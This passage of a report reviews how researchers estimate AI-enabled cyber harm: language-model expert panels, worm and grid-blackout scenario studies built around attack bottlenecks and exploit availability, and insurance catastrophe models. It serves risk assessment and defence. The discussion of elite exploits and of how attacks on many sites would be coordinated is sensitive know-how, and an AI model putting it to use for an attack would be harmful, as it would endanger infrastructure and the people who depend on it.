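The nine experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. SaferAI says that exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight, it asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in the role of five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. Most of the results in the table of nine scenarios are therefore based on a language model's estimates.

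SaferAI could compare the human and language model panels on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's increases in total harm were much larger than the model's, in places by more than a factor of ten. A minority of very high values pulled the human average above the middle half of the human distribution. Neither panel's total is a reliable reference point, but if the human experts were right, the results for the other scenarios are probably too low.

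The language model was also less consistent than the humans. It sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though, according to the prompt, this AI could also solve all the easier ones.

In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce the harm, the reduction may be partly an artefact of the language model's ranges. The model's rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Suppose the baseline number of attackers has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, which gives a PERT mean of 23.5. If the language model raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a range of 5 to 20, the mean falls by about half, to 11.5.

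#### A second test of language-model panels

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reran the ransomware exercise with panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study, so this was not a fully independent check. These panels' estimates also followed the human experts' well on probabilities and less well on quantities, but they did not all err on the low side. At the higher levels of AI ability, the Opus panel's estimates of extra attackers and attempts were higher than the humans'.

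Both simulated panels put the ransom too low, and their written reasoning showed why. The briefing gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five experts on each panel multiplied these figures to get an average over all victims and started from that, but the question was about only the victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level. Human experts can misread a question in the same way, but asking a human panel again takes weeks.

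Simulated experts' estimates vary much less than you would expect from their job titles. Before discussion, two roles played by the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points. After the panel shared its reasoning, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models hardly changed. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a real panel, and using several models would probably give a better idea of the uncertainty.

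Lorenz and Fritz also tested the panels on a question with a known answer by having them predict an AI agent's score on a hacking test from other agents' scores. Predictions from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by only about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that these models can judge AI models' abilities, but not that they can predict how many criminals will use those abilities.

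Agreement with humans is limited evidence too, because human panels disagree with each other. An earlier SaferAI study looked at a single input, the chance of successfully developing malware. Two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5 points.

### Two tests for the whole mapping

SaferAI told critics in 2026 that relying on two hacking tests was probably the method's main limitation. Some of its experts had complained that the task they were shown had nothing to do with the step they were estimating. The clearest case is ransom negotiation, which SaferAI accepted that neither test fits well. It chose Cybench for that step because the puzzles include cryptography, and better encryption might strengthen a gang's position. The phishing scenario, which showed the largest rise, was also estimated without any test of persuasion or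 fraud.

The choice of test also affects the estimated harm. The experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. BountyBench may be more realistic, or SaferAI may have chosen tasks from it that vary more in difficulty.

The harm estimate also stops rising once AI models solve every task, however much they improve after that. SaferAI plans to add cyber ranges, transcripts of AI models at work and records of real incidents as indicators. These would help, but each one gives the experts more combinations to judge.

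### When the inputs move together

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps is valid if each one is the chance that the step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. SaferAI asks its experts for these conditional probabilities, but it treats the remaining uncertainties about the inputs as largely independent of each other, which can distort the average.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and nobody knows whether the typical target is well or poorly defended. Each step succeeds 40% of the time against a good defence and 80% against a poor one, and the two are equally likely. The average for each step is 60%, so treating the steps as independent gives the whole attack a 7.8% chance of success. But a target with poor defences is likely to be weak at every step. If the chance is 40% at all five steps or 80% at all five, the attack's average chance of success is 16.9%, more than twice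 as high.

SaferAI captures part of this effect by taking all the inputs in each draw from the same expert, so an expert who expects high values throughout produces high totals. It could also add copulas, which are mathematical functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. SaferAI objects that experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each connection, and that poor estimates might do more harm than good.

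Attackers' behaviour also connects the inputs. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will probably try it, so a higher chance of success should also raise the number of attackers. In a 2026 exchange with SaferAI, one critic argued that such effects could change the total far more than refining any of the individual steps. SaferAI accepted that the effects were real.

### Defenders who never respond

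In the models, defences stay the same while attackers get better AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and add that a later version could include defenders' responses. The assumption is reasonable for the first months after a new AI model appears, but less reasonable for a forecast covering several years.

In the invented example, AI raised the harm from $200 million to $720 million. If defenders then halved the probability of success from 8% to 4%, the harm would fall to $360 million, still 80% above the starting point. To cancel AI's effect, they would have to cut the probability to 2.2%, less than half of what it was before AI. The cut has to be this large because better defences affect only one of the four inputs, unless they also discourage attackers or limit the damage.

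In the same exchange, SaferAI said the static nature of its models was probably their biggest drawback, along with the narrow choice of tests. It wasn't confident that other ways of estimating the total would handle the problem better.

The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, since the harm criminals cause without AI would continue. If a quarter of the added $520 million remained, the yearly total in the example would be $330 million.

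### What the average leaves out

The simulation's 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm. It doesn't mean that harm will exceed $1.7 billion in one year out of twenty. Even if the average were known to be exactly $200 million, some years would be much worse than others, and the method doesn't estimate how much worse. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes the final output as claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages, which is easy to misread as a forecast for a single year.

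The average should include rare disasters, because one huge loss raises it, but an expert who gives a typical damage figure and a plausible range is unlikely to account for an attack a thousand times as bad. The PERT distribution also has a maximum, so it assigns zero probability to any larger loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, with a few extreme losses making up much of the total, and recommend modelling that tail separately. For now, the method suits frequent crimes such as ransomware better than a single catastrophic attack.

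### Whether to ask for the total directly

The critic's more basic objection was that SaferAI might do better to show experts an AI model, describe everything it can do, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. Experts could then allow for profits, defenders and government action as they thought best. Agreement on the small questions might also hide disagreement about the formula, which the organisers choose.

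Multiplication makes shared errors worse. If experts overestimate all four inputs by 30%, the total will be 2.9 times the true value. But someone who guesses the total has to do much the same calculation in their head, where nobody can check it. SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that people who estimate a total may be imagining quite different attacks. It also cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but accepted that this might not hold for AI risk.

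The breakdown is also useful even if the total is wrong, because it shows where experts disagree. If two experts give only totals of $200 million and $700 million, a defender can't tell why they differ. With separate inputs, the defender can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of getting in, and then look for evidence on that. It is probably best to ask experts for the total both directly and through the breakdown, and to investigate any large gap. SaferAI wanted to do this but had not yet had the time or money.

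Raman, Newman and colleagues (2026), at the University of California, Berkeley, also use Bayesian networks to model cyber risk, but they aim to set risk thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, presents their approach and SaferAI's as the two main ones.

SaferAI has not yet checked its models against data on real incidents. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions at least make such a check possible. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, something is wrong with the model. But the check would need data on the particular kind of attack, because a tenfold rise in the small-firm ransomware scenario would add about $900 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of all cybercrime if, as Murray and colleagues say, that cost is in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

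## Scenario models of a destructive worm and a power blackout

An average yearly loss is a poor guide to an attack that might happen once in a generation. Researchers often study such an attack by choosing a loss, working out what would have to happen for an attack to cause it, and then asking who could do that and what stops them now.

A scenario study is largely a search for the bottleneck, the step where attackers are most likely to fail. Suppose an attack has two steps, and attackers manage the first 1% of the time and the second 80% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. An AI model that makes the second step certain raises the overall success rate only to 1%, while a model that raises the first step's success rate to 50% raises the overall rate to 40%.

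Researchers at GovAI applied this reasoning to a data-destroying computer worm and to a blackout across much of the United States. They found a fairly narrow technical bottleneck for the worm and none for the blackout.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Two such worms, both from 2017, may be the most expensive cyberattacks ever.

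Both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed by 2012 and kept secret for at least five years. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many users hadn't installed it.

North Korean hackers launched WannaCry on 12 May, apparently to raise money. It encrypted files, demanded a ransom and infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. Then a security researcher noticed that the worm checked for a particular web address before encrypting anything, and registered that address. This worked as a kill switch and prevented most further damage. Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of the total cost. They estimated about $1 billion by scaling up from the costs to English hospitals, and about $4 billion in an upper-end calculation.

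Russian hackers launched NotPetya on 27 June through an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. The worm spread only within networks it had entered, but some of those networks belonged to foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping firm Maersk. The best available study counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion at their customers. It left out victims in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections were, but it may also have counted sales that moved to rival firms as losses. Halstead and Righetti settled on about $10 billion. A cruder calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national cost gave only $2.6 billion, so the usual figure could be several times too high.

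### How a worse worm might have reached $100 billion

WannaCry had a kill switch, NotPetya's creators aimed it at one country, and a patch was available before either attack. Halstead and Righetti tried three ways of estimating what the worms could have done without these limits.

WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. At that rate, another eight hours would have brought 24 million infections and $210 billion in damage. Another 13 hours would have been enough to infect all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers, at a cost of $3.9 trillion. The second method assumes that NotPetya cost every country 0.5% of its national income, as the minister claimed for Ukraine, which gives $408 billion. The third starts from an official's claim that NotPetya ruined 5% of Ukraine's computers. The same share of the world's 2 billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them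 at $500 each would cost $50 billion. (Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, which doesn't match their own inputs.)

Loss estimates in the trillions of dollars are not credible. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and as defenders disconnect their networks. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work. The insurance market Lloyd's estimated a loss of $85 billion to $193 billion in a scenario where a worm infects tens of millions of machines. Halstead and Righetti concluded that the worst versions of the 2017 worms would have cost around $100 billion, and they use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit today. Both of their figures are order-of-magnitude judgements.

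Better defences may have lowered that limit. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and many companies now run software that looks for the unusual traffic a fast-spreading worm creates.

### Why the exploit looks like the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for one that, like EternalBlue, requires no action from the victim, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives that code at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems.

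The history of worms suggests that attackers are limited by a lack of such exploits. Of the 17 major worms on a list compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004, and many of those were probably the work of amateurs or lone professionals. Email filters and automatic patching then made worms much harder to build. The only two on the list since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, which both appeared within eleven weeks of the leak.

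Prices also suggest that a worm's exploit is harder to obtain than the code that encrypts or wipes files. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while that code sells for about $1,000. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year working on the EternalBlue exploit.

But the leak is also evidence against a single bottleneck. It gave everyone, including thousands of amateurs, a free elite exploit, yet both destructive worms came from states. Even the North Korean team made numerous coding errors. Building the rest of the worm must have been hard enough to stop most people in the few months before the patch was widely installed. An unknown developer built a worm, EternalRocks, from seven of the leaked tools within about a month, but it didn't destroy anything.

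This matters less if the same AI model can write both exploits and worms. Both tasks depend on general coding ability, so a model that is excellent at the first would probably help with the second.

### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes by the highest RAND tier they can reach. For each class, they multiply two probabilities to get *p*, the chance that the class launches a major worm in a given year. Capability is the chance that an attacker in the class can write an elite exploit and build the rest of the worm. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would launch such a worm if able to. The model then combines the classes:

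Expected damage = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. The model covers only the first major worm of the year, because that attack might lead to better defences or to copycats. These are the authors' own median estimates without better AI, with the product worked out in the last column:

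| Highest tier | Willing | Can write an elite exploit | Can build the rest | Chance of attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| OC2 | 85% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.007% |
| OC3 | 4% | 6% | 33% | 0.08% |
| OC4 | 4% | 33% | 100% | 1.3% |
| OC5 | 3% | 95% | 100% | 2.9% |

Amateurs are willing to launch a destructive worm but lack the skill, while the leading states could launch one but mostly don't want to. The chance that at least one of the five classes of attacker launches a worm in a given year is about 4%.

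If AI raises the OC2 attackers' chance of writing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changes nothing else, the chance of an attack from that class rises to 1.7%, and the overall chance to about 6%. If AI also raises their chance of building the rest, supposedly the easier step, from 8% to 50%, the overall chance more than doubles to about 14%. In Halstead and Righetti's full simulation, which also includes AI's help to the other classes, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm.

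That may be too low, because the model assumes everyone in a class is equally capable. It treats a 25% capability as a 25% chance that every OC2 hacker can write the exploit and a 75% chance that none can. The survey respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers. If a quarter of even 10,000 could write elite exploits, that would be 2,500 people, and it would be surprising if none of them could finish the worm. The authors say that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

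Willingness is even harder to estimate, and hacking tests can't settle disagreements about it. The authors put the chance that any OC3 group would launch a worm at 4%, while the median expert they surveyed said 60% and the median superforecaster said 90%. For the leading states, the authors said 3% and the experts 35%. Multiplying each group's medians gives a yearly chance of about 4% for the authors, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. The historical rate, based on two major worms between 2009 and 2025, is about 13% a year.

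### The survey

The authors ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and invited 33 people. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the first round, in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts answered the second, in December 2025 and January 2026. The estimates of capability and willingness come from the second round.

The first round asked about the risk in 2026, first with no further progress in AI. It then asked respondents to imagine a study at the end of 2025 which found that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. They were to assume that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards. The medians were as follows, with the first two baseline figures calculated from the reported ratios:

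| | No further AI progress | AI that enables elite exploits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| Expected damage from all such worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

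Halstead and Righetti summarise this as the probability roughly tripling and expected damage rising two- to fivefold. They don't believe the baseline totals, which are about ten times the historical average of around $1 billion a year. Very small probabilities of extreme damage explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage.

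The ratios are more useful than the totals, but they are still based on the opinions of about twenty people. The experts were not a representative sample, and some had commented on earlier drafts of the study. All of them had read a shortened draft that omitted the authors' estimates, so their agreement that elite exploits are the bottleneck is not entirely independent evidence.

The median expert and superforecaster both thought that releasing such a model with restricted access and safeguards would reduce the risk compared with free downloads, and so would giving selected defenders a four-month head start. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months would be long enough to fix so many flaws.

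### What changed in 2026

The survey ended about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The median expert had expected AI to reach the elite-exploit level in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the study gives different years in different places). The authors now think those forecasts look conservative.

Halstead and Righetti had good reason to change their minds. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the model exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws. It also built an attack on the FreeBSD operating system that needed no action from the victim and gave full control of the machine, but far fewer than 10 million machines run FreeBSD. Halstead and Righetti knew of no single exploit by Mythos that met all four conditions, but they found it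 hard to rule out that a downloadable model of that ability, without safeguards, would reach their level.

GPT-6 Astra's attack on a hardened browser doesn't settle the question, because browser attacks usually require the victim to visit a page. The OpenAI specialists who tested Astra may also get far more out of a model than the moderately skilled hackers the survey asked about, who would have three months.

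A worm might exploit a newly patched flaw instead of a zero-day. Anthropic reported that Mythos had written proof-of-concept exploits for 18 of 21 newly disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch. Halstead and Righetti estimate that 90% of the users of a popular program install a patch within two weeks to three months. WannaCry spread in 2017, two months after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. An attacker who needed only hours would find many more machines unprotected, although turning a proof of concept into a worm would take extra work.

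### What a $100 billion blackout would take

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a blackout would need to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in losses. That is 700 million person-days without power, with a loss of about $143 per person-day.

The number of people a blackout must affect to cost $100 billion depends heavily on the cost per person. In a 2015 Lloyd's scenario (Fortune, 2015), a blackout of about four days cuts power to 93 million Americans and costs $243 billion. That is about $650 per person per day, which is high partly because Lloyd's included indirect losses. At that rate, a week-long blackout would need to affect only 22 million people to cost $100 billion.

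Either version would be far larger than anything so far. GovAI estimates that its blackout would cause about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. In the best-known case, in December 2015, hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, or at most about 56,000 customer-days. The United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), but a senior energy official warned that the grid's expansion to supply AI was giving attackers more targets.

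GovAI examined two ways of causing such a blackout. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, so that the power stayed off until utilities repaired or replaced it. Or the attacker could start a cascade, in which failures in one part of the grid overload others, and then prevent operators from restoring power. The attacker would need to prevent restoration because a blackout that operators reverse in a day does only a seventh of the damage.

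### Why no single skill is enough

Both routes require attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI found no narrow technical bottleneck in either. The limit appears to be operational capacity, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills across all those targets.

Suppose an attacker needs to disable 50 sites and has a 90% chance of success at each. If the attacker tries exactly 50 and the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling them all is about 0.5%. Preparing more attacks than necessary improves those odds but raises the risk of discovery. In the Lloyd's scenario, as the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, pointed out, the attacker had to disable only 10% of the targeted generators. At a 10% success rate, however, 50 successes would take 500 intrusions. If each intrusion had a 1% chance of discovery, the chance that all 500 went unnoticed would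 be less than 1%.

One discovery might not stop the attack. The Council also described the sharing of warnings between utilities as in its infancy. A better exploit would raise the success rate at some sites, but the attacker would still have to prepare the other sites, keep the preparations secret and get the timing right.

In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) also calls a large-scale attack on the grid extremely difficult. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, an earlier analysis published online, outlines three scenarios that could cost about $100 billion but describes its conclusions as tentative.

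GovAI concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards designed specifically for it. If AI could help less skilled attackers carry out an attack this complicated, it would probably already pose more serious risks elsewhere. The most capable states may be able to carry it out today, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside an active conflict. It is unclear how further help from AI would affect the risk.

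A $10 billion blackout may be a more useful threshold, and GovAI considers it qualitatively easier to cause. At the same cost per person, it would leave 10 million people without power for a week. That is still about a thousand times as much disruption as the largest recorded grid attack caused.

### Which bottlenecks AI could remove

| | Destructive worm | Week-long US blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Largest recorded case | About $10 billion | About one ten-thousandth of the disruption needed |
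| Main bottleneck | An elite exploit | Coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets |
| What AI could remove | The exploit bottleneck, and probably much of the work on the rest of the worm | Some of the labour at each target |
| What would remain | Patching, network monitoring, fear of punishment | Differences between sites, secrecy, timing, recovery by operators, fear of retaliation |
| Evidence that would raise the estimate | Moderately skilled people writing elite exploits with AI | AI agents succeeding against many different, defended industrial networks at once |

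A worm's author needs one exploit, which the worm reuses on every vulnerable machine, while a grid attacker may have to solve a somewhat different problem at each site. Progress in writing exploits is therefore better evidence about the risk of a destructive worm than about the risk of a blackout.

A shortage of skilled attackers may not protect the grid for long, however, because a developer can run many copies of an AI agent without recruiting or training them. Mythos Preview has already completed some attacks on AISI's simulated industrial network. If agents could do as well against a hundred different real sites, the shortage of skilled people would matter much less. Success on one network wouldn't show that they could, and a test of this would have to include defenders, varied equipment and the need to act at many sites together.

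The most direct evidence on worms would come from a trial like the one in the survey question, in which moderately skilled hackers try to develop elite exploits with a current model. RAND's trial used older models and easier tasks. A sudden fall in exploit prices could be another warning sign. Halstead and Righetti argue that if thousands of lone hackers could write elite exploits, the supply would grow and prices would collapse, but the top price at one broker rose from $3 million in 2019 to at least $7 million. Prices could also fall because buyers had started using AI themselves.

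Evidence could also lower the estimate. If defenders used a model to find and patch most of the serious flaws before attackers had a comparable one, the worm's main bottleneck could return. How quickly users install patches would then matter as much as how quickly developers write them.

### What a few scenarios can miss

The two bottlenecks may not stay separate. The security company Centrii estimated that an attack on the batteries supporting the Texas grid could cost $12 billion to $65 billion, Batteries International reported. Centrii thinks compromising about 1,500 units, 5.4% of the fleet, could destabilise the grid and affect 30 million people. If those units shared software, one exploit might work on all of them, and an attack on the grid would start to resemble a worm. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) warns that changes in how Americans generate, store and control power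 bring large benefits but also create "dire cyber vulnerabilities".

Centrii's figure warrants some caution because the company sells risk assessments to owners of energy infrastructure, and destabilising a grid does not necessarily keep it down. At $143 per person per day, the blackout would have to last about three days to reach $12 billion and about 15 days to reach $65 billion.

The worm study also deliberately leaves out some possibilities. Attackers might combine several weaker exploits or build a worm that spreads when people visit popular websites. An AI-driven worm might rewrite its own code after release to get around defences. Halstead and Righetti accept that these could become dangerous before AI can write elite exploits. A company that tested only for elite exploits could therefore miss the first model that made a destructive worm practical.

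Accidents are also easy to underestimate, because an estimate of how many people would want to cause $10 billion of damage leaves out those who would cause it by mistake. Some survey respondents thought less skilled attackers were especially likely to do this. NotPetya's creators apparently meant to hurt Ukraine, but it damaged companies around the world, including in Russia. WannaCry may have escaped before it was ready.

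A worm attack and a blackout may also happen together. A worm that spread during a blackout would hit hospitals already running on emergency power, and the same specialists might have to deal with both. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* argues that the US government needs to improve how it handles even smaller cyberattacks, particularly how agencies coordinate. Poor coordination would lengthen both emergencies, and adding up separate damage estimates for each would miss the extra damage caused by the delay.

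Even with accurate estimates for two scenarios, analysts would know little about the total risk. If there were 20 independent ways to cause a $100 billion loss, each with a 1% chance per year, the chance of at least one such loss in a year would be about 18%. The chance from any two of them would be only about 2%.

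## Insurance models and the probability of extreme losses

An insurer with thousands of corporate customers needs to know how likely it is to face a loss that could bankrupt it. Insurers estimate this with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of events to calculate the yearly chance of a loss of any given size. A handful of detailed scenarios can't provide these probabilities. Engineers first built catastrophe models for hurricanes and earthquakes. The cyber versions are newer and rest on much less data, and nobody has yet published a convincing estimate of how AI changes their results.

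### From a list of events to a curve

CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models to insurers, builds its catastrophe model from three components. *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities*, a 2024 study by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and CyberCube, describes them as frequency (how often an event happens), footprint (which companies it affects) and severity (how much each company loses). Together, the three components produce an event set, a long list of possible disasters with a rate and a loss for each.

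The model estimates severity with a damage function, which converts a physical effect, such as hours of downtime, into a financial loss. Suppose a retailer earns $1 million a day and loses 60% of that whenever its cloud provider is down. A five-day outage costs it $3 million. If its policy excludes the first 12 hours and has a $2 million limit, the insured loss is $2.7 million before the limit, and the insurer pays $2 million. The model repeats this calculation for every company in the footprint and adds up the results.

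Here is a complete event set with invented numbers. A real one has thousands of rows.

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Yearly rate of a loss at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider down for weeks | 0.2% | $120 billion | 0.2% | 500 years |
| Destructive worm | 0.8% | $40 billion | 1% | 100 years |
| Cloud provider down for days | 2% | $15 billion | 3% | 33 years |
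| Ransomware in a software update | 4% | $5 billion | 7% | 14 years |
| Failure of a popular payroll program | 10% | $1 billion | 17% | 6 years |

The fourth column is the running total of the rates, starting from the top of the table. Plotting it against the size of the loss gives the exceedance curve. If the events are independent and their combined rate is λ, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), so a rate of 17% means a chance of 15.6%. For rare events, the rate and the chance are almost the same. The average loss is $1.16 billion a year, and the two rarest events contribute almost half of it.

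The return period is one divided by the rate. A 100-year loss has a 1% chance of happening in any year, including the year after the last one, and a 26% chance of happening at least once in thirty years. A British exercise in May 2026 included a simulated windstorm with insured losses of £12 billion to £16 billion, which Verisk's *DyGIST 2026* (2026) reports as at least a 1-in-100-year loss for the UK.

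British and EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive roughly a 1-in-200-year loss. Guy Carpenter's *Through the Looking Glass* (2023) compared commercial models of the global cyber insurance market and found that their estimates of the 1-in-200-year loss ranged from about $16 billion to about $33 billion. These estimates are fairly close given how little data exists, but the models may share mistakes.

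### When everyone depends on the same supplier

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, totaling $100 million, and the chance of more than 25 in a year is less than 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies use one cloud provider, which has a 1% chance per year of failing and costing each of them $10 million. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century.

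Insurers use the term accumulation for the risk that one event causes many claims at once. It is the main reason a cyber catastrophe model can't just multiply the risk of a single company by the number of companies insured. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics, which reports that three firms controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024 and that three companies process 97% of credit card transactions. A failure at one of these firms can therefore lead to claims from customers who have nothing else in common. The study concludes that extreme cyber accumulation is by definition more than private insurers can cover.

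Modellers need to know which companies depend on which suppliers, but they often lack this information. A company itself may not know that its payroll service runs on the same cloud as its website. Modellers also need to know how much an outage would disrupt each company, because some may be able to switch to a second provider within an hour while others would have to stop work.

AI adds a new kind of shared supplier. If thousands of companies build their customer service, coding and security on the same few AI models, a flaw in one model could affect all of them at once, whether or not an attacker exploits it.

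### How AI enters the model

Guy Carpenter and CyberCube considered whether AI would change frequency, footprint or severity at each stage of an attack. They expected more frequent attacks, and thought that some events previously too small to count as catastrophes would become large enough. They also expected larger footprints, because attackers could approach more targets at once and move faster through the networks they entered. Severity could also rise if AI helped attackers avoid detection for longer, since the time they spend inside a network may be the most important influence on the damage.

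The study did not predict that these effects would add up to a simple increase. Attack rates have tended to rise and fall in waves as defenders catch up with each new method, and the study predicted that AI would shorten the waves. It also predicted a wider gap between well-resourced companies, which might become safer, and small ones, which might not. The wider gap has an uncertain effect on the probability of extreme losses, because an attack on a small company causes a small loss unless the attackers use the company to reach a widely used supplier.

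The study then reimagined two past attacks. In the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, the hackers ran about 9,000 database queries, of which only 265 returned personal information. An AI model could have found the valuable records with fewer queries and disguised the outgoing traffic, which Equifax noticed after it renewed an expired security certificate. This is plausible, but the hackers had already taken the data of almost half of all Americans, so better searching could not have made the breach much bigger. The study also mentions a more worrying version, in which the same attack hits several credit bureaus at once. The other example was the Ryuk ransomware of 2018 and 2019, which AI might have helped to rewrite its own code to escape detection.

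Neither example included a loss figure. CyberCube had added generative AI to its model of ordinary, frequent losses but was still deciding when a failure of a shared AI system would belong in the catastrophe model. The study also predates any AI model that could complete a long simulated intrusion by itself, so its view that defenders would have "a distinct advantage", other things being equal, should be reassessed.

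*CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a broader framework that CyberCube published in September 2026. The framework is a grid that sets six families of AI losses against eleven types of insurance policy. The two families most relevant to catastrophic attacks are adversarial exploitation, in which someone uses AI as a weapon, and supply chain failure, in which a fault in a shared model or its infrastructure can hit every user at once. CyberCube left all 66 squares blank for insurers to mark as covered, unclear or excluded, because coverage depends on the wording of their own policies.

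Leaving the grid blank is honest, but it also shows how far insurers are from having a loss curve for AI. They don't yet know which policies would pay. They also can't see their exposure well, because an external scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for or which systems it has connected to it. Two companies with the same AI supplier could have very different losses if that supplier failed.

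### The mathematics of a heavy tail

The far end of an exceedance curve usually needs a formula, because too few real events are that large. A common choice is the Pareto distribution. For losses above a threshold *u*, the chance that a loss reaches some larger size *x* is:

P(loss ≥ *x*, given loss ≥ *u*) = (*u* / *x*)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If the threshold is $10 billion, the chance that an event above it reaches $100 billion is (10/100)^α, which is 3.2% when α is 1.5 and 7.9% when α is 1.1. An event above $100 billion has the same chance of reaching $1 trillion.

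The average loss above the threshold *u* is *u* plus the integral of (*u* / *x*)^α from *u* to infinity. When α is above 1, this average equals α*u* / (α − 1). With a $10 billion threshold, it is $30 billion when α is 1.5 and $110 billion when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the integral diverges and the average is infinite.

The loss from any attack is finite, so when a model has an infinite mean, the average loss an insurer calculates in practice depends on the maximum loss the modeller assumes. With alpha at exactly 1 and losses capped at $1 trillion, the average loss above the threshold is $56 billion. With a cap of $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, it is $102 billion. Data on ordinary attacks cannot determine which cap is right.

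AI could change this curve in two ways. Suppose that an event above $10 billion has a 5% yearly rate and alpha is 1.5. AI might double the number of such events and leave their relative sizes alone, or it might leave the number alone and lower alpha to 1.1:

| | Starting point | Twice as many events | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $10 billion | 5% a year | 10% | 5% |
| At least $100 billion | 0.16% | 0.32% | 0.40% |
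| At least $1 trillion | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Average yearly loss from these events | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | $5.5 billion |

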